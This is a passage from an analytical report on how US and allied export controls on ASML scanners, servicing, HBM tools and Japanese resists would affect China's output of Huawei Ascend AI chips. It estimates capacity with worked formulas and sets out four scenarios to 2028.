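more chambers than they needed for themselves. ASML might notice by comparing orders with the number of pulses each laser had fired, but it would have to trust the fabs' data or inspect the machines. Smaller parts would be harder to track.

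Output of advanced chips would probably fall, as supporters of a ban argue, because nobody in China can yet do all of ASML's work. But the scanner fleet would be unlikely to collapse within a year. New Chinese scanners would not make up the losses quickly. Even if cannibalising machines for parts kept losses to 4% a year, a fleet of 343 scanners would lose about 14 a year. The 20 machines that Aishengna plans for 2027 would match the output of only about six of those, even if they reached 100 wafers an hour, and they would be less accurate.

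@lithos_graphein raises a different objection, that if ASML withdrew, Chinese companies would be free to service and dismantle a fleet worth more than $25 billion, and could use data from the machines to develop their own scanners. Critics cited by IO+ also expect Chinese chipmakers to take apart, modify and copy the machines.

The argument about dismantling is weak because dismantling already happens. The Shenzhen EUV project relies on it, and AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies can do the same with the DUV machines they own. A state-backed programme that wanted to study a complete NXT:1980i could take one apart today. That would cost about €65 million and reduce the fleet by 0.3%. Taking apart another hundred would teach engineers little more about the design.

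The larger effect of a ban would be to force China to build its own service industry. Engineers who had to keep hundreds of scanners running would learn which parts fail first, how the lens and stages drift, and how to correct the drift. A toolmaker can't learn this from one dismantled machine. According to Huxiu, Fouquet says China would keep such skills even if the policy later changed. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also expects the MATCH Act to speed up Chinese competitors. ASML has service revenue to protect, but the reasoning is sound.

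The claim about machine data is harder to judge. If the data is hidden even from the fabs, ASML's departure would not make it readable. Chinese engineers would have to get past the software's protections and then work out what thousands of measurements meant. They could try this now, but most fabs have good reason not to risk ASML's support. A ban would remove that reason, so Chinese toolmakers would probably have better data within a few years, though not better lenses or lasers.

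Much of the disagreement is about timing. If a ban took effect in mid-2027, most of the lost output would probably come from 2028 onwards. Chinese toolmakers would benefit later, as AI Futures Project's median date for commercial 7 nm production on Chinese scanners is 2035. Even if experience from servicing brought that forward by two years, China would have fewer advanced chips around 2030 and more after 2033. The American Enterprise Institute worries most about the AI chips Huawei can make in the next few years, so it can accept that trade-off. @lithos_graphein thinks Washington need not hurry, because the chips China makes with today's scanners will become obsolete anyway.

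## Converting equipment limits into numbers of AI chips

How much a ban on scanners or servicing would hold back Chinese AI depends on how many AI chips the lost machines would have made. Two formulas give the conversion. The first is for wafers:

wafers per month = scanners × exposures per hour × hours in a month × productive share / immersion exposures per wafer

An exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the scanner. The productive share is the part of the month the scanner spends on wafers for sale. The fab then cuts each wafer into dies, which are separate pieces of silicon, and a packaging plant joins one or more dies with memory:

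AI chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield / dies per chip

### One ASML scanner and one Chinese scanner

The example is the Ascend 950, Huawei's newest AI chip in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, says each chip contains two logic dies of roughly 400 mm², made with SMIC's N+3 process.

ASML rates the NXT:1980Fi at 330 wafers an hour. The older NXT:1980Di manages 275, according to de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016), in *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives an uptime above 97%, but a working scanner also waits for wafers, runs tests and repeats layers that the fab has stripped off, so a productive share of 70% is a more realistic assumption. With the 34 immersion steps that ASML forecast for a 7 nm chip in 2016, one scanner supports

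330 × 730 × 0.70 / 34 ≈ 4,960 wafers a month

A round wafer loses some rectangular dies at its edge. A standard approximation for a 300 mm wafer and a 400 mm² die gives

π × 150² / 400 − π × 300 / √(2 × 400) = 176.7 − 33.3 ≈ 143 dies

SMIC doesn't publish its yield. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of Huawei's Kirin phone dies, at 137 mm² each, are good. If defects fall at random, that implies 0.26 of them per square centimetre, and the share of 400 mm² dies without a defect is

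e^(−4 × 0.26) ≈ 35%

Epoch AI also assumes that 80% of packages work in its estimates for older Ascend chips. The combined yield is then 28%, and each wafer produces

143 × 0.28 / 2 ≈ 20 chips

Suppose a Chinese scanner reaches the 100 wafers an hour that Raaijmakers considers commercially viable, is productive 40% of the time, and lowers the die yield to 20% because its overlay is worse. The example also assumes that the scanner can print 7 nm layers, which nobody has shown.

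| Input | ASML scanner | Chinese scanner | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed per hour | 330 | 100 | ASML's rating; Raaijmakers' threshold |
| Hours in a month | 730 | 730 | 8,760 hours a year |
| Productive share | 70% | 40% | Assumptions |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 34 | 34 | ASML's forecast in Semiconductor Engineering |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 143 | Die size from Epoch AI |
| Die yield | 35% | 20% | Epoch AI's example; assumption |
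| Packaging yield | 80% | 80% | Epoch AI |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| **Wafers per month** | **4,960** | **860** | |
| **Ascend 950s per month** | **99,000** | **9,800** | |

The ASML scanner could thus support about 1.2 million Ascend 950s a year, and the Chinese one about 118,000. At five wafers an hour, which is closer to what Raaijmakers expects of the current machines, the Chinese scanner could support about 5,900.

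A real fab would not get 1.2 million AI chips from a single scanner. Fabs spread the layers over many machines, often keep a critical layer on the same scanner to avoid overlay errors, and need spare capacity for breakdowns and development work. But even if the formula overestimates output by a factor of three, AI chips use surprisingly little scanner time.

The American Enterprise Institute reached a similar result with a rougher method. It capped each of the about 90 immersion scanners China bought in 2024 at 2.4 million passes a year and concluded that together they could sustain "several million" 7 nm wafers. The formula above gives 5.4 million.

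### What moves the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time for the ASML scanner, starting from 1.2 million chips a year.

| Input changed | Values tried | Ascend chips per scanner per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed | 275 wafers an hour | 1.0 million |
| Productive share | 50–90% | 0.9–1.5 million |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 50 | 0.8 million |
| Die yield | 20–60% | 0.7–2.0 million |
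| Die size | 665 mm², as in the older Ascend 910C | 0.3 million |

Die size matters most because larger dies reduce both the number that fit on a wafer and the share that work. Only about 80 of the 910C's larger dies fit on a wafer, and at the same defect density just 18% of them are good, so each wafer makes fewer than six 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 for this reason, since it could no longer rely on dies from TSMC.

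Yield is the least certain input. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process. But an AI processor has many identical cores, so Huawei can switch off a faulty core and still sell the die, which raises the usable yield above the 35% calculated here.

The number of exposures could also exceed 34, because N+3 packs transistors more tightly than the 7 nm processes ASML had in mind in 2016. For a Chinese scanner, however, speed matters most, because the difference between five and 100 wafers an hour changes the result twentyfold.

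### How many 7 nm wafers SMIC can make

SMIC doesn't disclose its 7 nm capacity either. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate for 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. By the first formula, the 2026 figure takes

60,000 / 4,960 ≈ 12 scanners

or 36 if the formula is three times too generous. That is about a tenth of the 343 immersion scanners ASML has delivered to China, so the size of the fleet doesn't explain why SMIC makes so few 7 nm wafers.

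China's total could be higher because Huawei is building its own fabs. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a forecast that the fabs could match or overtake SMIC's capacity in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* says only that they could exceed comparable SMIC lines once they are fully running.

SMIC's public statements are of limited help in estimating how many AI chips it makes. The company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). But the capacity figure covers all its fabs, most of which make older kinds of chips. In the third quarter, revenue rose to a record $3.19 billion. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited unexpectedly strong AI-related demand (Ma,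 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). The products he listed were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which go into AI servers but aren't AI processors.

Analysts disagree about whether 7 nm capacity is in short supply. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips by the end of 2025. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Adding up the orders is one way to test these views.

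Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which at 20 per wafer takes 4,500 wafers a month. It also expects 430,000 910Cs. If SMIC made all their dies, instead of Huawei using up its stock from TSMC, that would take another 6,300. Phones need a similar amount. A wafer yields about 320 good Kirin dies, so 40 million phones a year would take

40 million / 320 / 12 ≈ 10,400 wafers a month

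The AI chip designer Cambricon aims to produce 500,000 chips in 2026 and competes with Huawei for the same wafers (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). If its chips are like Huawei's 950, they would need 2,100 wafers a month. That brings the total to between 17,000 and 23,000 wafers a month, less than 40% of SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000.

Fifteen companies would be unlikely to queue if more than half the capacity were unused, so either SMIC has fewer working 7 nm lines than SemiAnalysis thinks, or its yields are much lower than those assumed here. If yields were half as high, the same orders would require 34,000 to 47,000 wafers a month, and the smaller designers could easily use the remaining capacity. Huawei, as SMIC's most important customer, could then have enough wafers while the others ran short.

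Slow production also delays the benefit of new capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months from starting a wafer to packaging an Ascend processor, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. Most of the Ascend chips that Huawei receives in 2026 therefore began as wafers between May 2025 and April 2026, when SMIC's capacity was closer to 45,000 than to 60,000. The delay also makes it harder to raise yields, because engineers may wait most of a year to see whether a change worked.

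### Why estimates of Ascend output differ

Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that the number would be at most 200,000, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The figures most likely differ because Kessler meant only chips that China could make by itself, whereas Epoch AI counts every Ascend chip, wherever its parts were made. The American Enterprise Institute says that most of the 2025 chips used TSMC dies that China had imported before US sanctions stopped the trade. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through the company Sophgo.

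Some figures count dies and others count chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. DanX, in *invezz news on Huawei*, adds that the 2025 total was about 1 million dies. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B one. If 300,000 910Cs used 600,000 of the dies and the other 400,000 went into single-die chips, Huawei made

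300,000 + 400,000 = 700,000 chips

in 2025, fairly close to Epoch AI's 800,000.

The same arithmetic gives about 1 million chips for 2026, well below Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Bloomberg's report dates from 2025, though, before Huawei began making the 950 in volume. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, a version with slower memory than HBM
- 430,000 of the 910C, with HBM from a foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025
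- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with smuggled HBM

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. Huawei's revenue forecast offers a rough check:

$12 billion / 1.5 million = $8,000 per chip

That is much less than the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, but it is plausible if the 950PR, which makes up half the total, sells for far less. The estimate for smuggled HBM is the weakest part. Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in two Samsung distributors' sales and calls it highly speculative.

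### Comparing computing power

By number of chips, Huawei's expected output in 2026 is a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In computing power it is less than 4%. Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one 950 counts as 0.51 H100s. The 910C counts as about 0.79. Huawei's total is then

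1.07 million × 0.51 + 0.43 million × 0.79 ≈ 0.88 million

H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. An average Nvidia chip sold in 2026 does the work of nearly seven from Huawei.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice what Huawei is likely to make all year. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

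Peak speed probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Using 0.60 instead of 0.79 would cut Huawei's total to about 0.8 million. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run on Ascend chips despite help from Huawei's engineers.

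Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch data, and it often matters more than arithmetic when a model is generating text. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2026 output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 1.4% in bandwidth. Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in its newest design, which helps with very large models but doesn't increase its total arithmetic or bandwidth.

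### Why memory binds before scanners

Suppose SMIC gives Huawei's AI chips 20,000 wafers a month, the most that SemiAnalysis thought they would need. At 20 chips per wafer, that is enough for

20,000 × 12 × 20 = 4.8 million

If the die yield is only 20%, these wafers would be enough for 2.7 million Ascend 950s a year. (SemiAnalysis writes that they would make "millions of Ascend die per month", but even with a perfect yield, a month's output would hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, so SemiAnalysis probably means per year.) The HBM available in 2026 is enough for only 750,000 chips, and the Chinese part of it for only 240,000.

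Since the start of 2025 American rules have blocked the sale of HBM to China, but Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in the last months before that. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those, according to Wccftech. A 910C uses eight, so the hoard was enough for

13 million / 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

if none went to waste. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These rates are for the last month of each year, so Epoch AI accounts for lower production earlier in the year. It also allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip. Without these two adjustments, its estimate of how many AI chips Chinese HBM could support in 2026 would be four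 times as high.

CXMT also has to raise its yield. If each layer of a stack has a 95% chance of being good and properly connected, an eight-layer stack works

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

of the time and a 12-layer stack only 54%. Epoch AI thinks that CXMT is mostly making eight-layer stacks, and that Huawei offers a 950DT with less memory for that reason. In September 2026 CXMT announced volume production of a new generation of memory, reported in Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, but the first products were for phones.

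HBM production also needs foreign machines. CXMT has to etch deep holes through each wafer, fill them with copper, grind the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cut it up and bond the dies. Epoch AI lists the main suppliers of equipment for similar stacking work:

| Step | Main suppliers | Export controls, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
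| Lining and filling them | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Limited |
| Holding thin wafers on carriers | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Cutting out the dies | Disco, Panasonic (Japan) and others | No |

Japan could therefore limit China's AI chips through memory as well as through photoresist and tracks. Disco's grinders and saws may matter as much as any part of a scanner. The MATCH Act's ban on tools for making the vertical connections would affect AI chips sooner than its ban on scanners, though it gets less attention.

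HBM supply limits how many of its best chips Huawei can make, but poor yields at SMIC probably limit the total. The 950PR uses ordinary low-power memory, which CXMT makes in large amounts, so Huawei could build millions of these chips if logic dies were plentiful. It planned only 750,000. Limited demand for a chip with slow memory or problems with packaging may explain this, but poor yields are at least as likely a reason.

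Etching and deposition tools come next. To go from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, SMIC needs only four more scanners by the formula, or 12 with a generous allowance. But suppose each wafer goes through 150 etching steps, and an etching chamber handles 15 wafers an hour for 70% of the month. The extra capacity then takes

20,000 × 150 / (15 × 730 × 0.70) ≈ 390 chambers

which is about a hundred machines with four chambers each. SMIC can buy many of them from Naura, AMEC or Tokyo Electron, so they limit how fast it can expand more than what it can make now. Scanners come last among the four limits, at least until 2028.

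### Four cases to 2028

The cases below cover Huawei, which makes most of China's AI chips. Cases 2 to 4 assume that a ban starts in July 2027, about when the MATCH Act's deadlines would fall if it became law at the end of 2026. The ranges, in millions of H100-equivalents, are judgements based on the calculations in the text.

| Case | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Present rules continue | 0.5–1.2 | 0.8–2.5 |
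| 2. No new immersion scanners | 0.5–1.2 | 0.7–2.4 |
| 3. Servicing ends as well | 0.5–1.2 | 0.4–2.0 |
| 4. Japanese resists stop, but servicing continues | 0.4–1.2 | 0.1–1.7 |

**Present rules continue.** Huawei's output may not grow at all in 2027. If CXMT expands steadily, an average of about 33,000 HBM wafers a month will go into that year's AI chips, compared with about 9,400 for those of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to slip from 75% to 70% as rivals grow, so Chinese memory would support

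240,000 × (33,000 / 9,400) × (70 / 75) ≈ 790,000

chips like the 950DT, or 0.4 million H100-equivalents. Another 750,000 chips with slower memory would add nearly as much. The total of about 0.8 million is slightly below the figure for 2026, even though CXMT's HBM output more than triples, because the foreign stockpile will be gone. Huawei has moved the next chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, as Ma reports. A faster chip raises the total only if it gets more computing out of each gigabyte of memory.

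For 2028 Epoch AI estimates just under 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM alone. Chips with slower memory and smuggled HBM could double that. SMIC's wafers might then become a limit too. Each wafer of 950s provides about 10 H100-equivalents, and this figure will probably not rise much, because Huawei plans to get most of its next improvements from using more silicon per chip. SMIC's next process, N+4, adds only about 20% to transistor density. With 20,000 wafers a month, the ceiling is

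20,000 × 12 × 10 = 2.4 million

H100-equivalents a year, so SMIC would have to assign more wafers or improve its yield to go further.

**No new immersion scanners.** Before 2029, this case differs little from the first. SMIC's advanced fabs already can't buy new ASML immersion scanners, and the dozen they might need could come from other Chinese fabs. The ban would affect memory makers more. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that CXMT's total capacity will grow by about 150,000 wafers a month between 2026 and 2028. If each memory wafer takes 20 immersion exposures, CXMT would need about 18 more scanners by the formula, and perhaps 50 in practice. It could reduce that need by making less memory for phones and more for AI.

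The ban would matter much more around 2030. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month by then and Huawei produces 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. At 20 exposures per wafer, memory alone would occupy

2 million × 20 / (330 × 730 × 0.70) ≈ 240 scanners

even under ideal conditions, which is 70% of the fleet ASML has delivered. China couldn't expand that far without many more scanners from ASML, or Chinese ones that work well.

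If servicing ended as well, most of the damage would come after 2028, because fabs could draw on spare parts and old machines until then. SMIC could also protect its AI chip production by reserving its best scanners for it. If SMIC's 7 nm capacity fell by 30%, from 80,000 wafers a month to 56,000, it could still set aside 20,000 of those for Huawei's AI chips by making fewer phone chips.

It couldn't protect their yield in the same way. If worse overlay lowered the die yield from 35% to 25%, the ceiling would drop from 2.4 million H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. CXMT would have the same problem with memory. The low end of the range assumes that both companies lose laser chambers faster than China can refurbish them.

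**If supplies of Japanese resists stopped,** fabs would run out of immersion resist between September 2027 and June 2028, because stocks can last 2 to 11 months. SMIC works slowly, so wafers already past their last immersion layer would keep arriving for another two or three months. Huawei's supply of new AI chips in 2028 would range from almost none to about eight months' worth, the widest range of any case.

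But AI chips need very little resist. At 2 millilitres per coating, 20,000 wafers a month use

20,000 × 34 × 2 ml = 1,360 litres

or roughly 1.4 tonnes. China imported 1,939 tonnes of resist of all kinds from Japan in May 2026. HBM production would need a few tonnes more. A single cooperative buyer in a third country could supply that much, so Japan would have to prevent even small leaks for the ban to work. Nata's claimed capacity of about 4 tonnes a month is in the same range, but its resist is unproven at 7 nm. If smuggling or substitution succeeded, Huawei's output would stay close to that of the first case.

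Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone could produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Huawei's output would be between 0.1% and 2.5% of that in all four cases. The difference between the best and worst outcomes, 2.4 million H100-equivalents, is less than Broadcom shipped for Google in four months of 2026.

Chinese AI companies would have to find elsewhere any computing power that Huawei couldn't supply. Suppose they want 5 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Under present rules, Huawei's supply would fall 2.5 to 4.2 million short. If supplies of Japanese resist stopped, the gap would be 3.3 to 4.9 million. Other Chinese designers could fill a little of the gap, but they depend on the same wafers and memory. Nvidia's H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so China would need to import several million H200s or rent the equivalent in data centres abroad.
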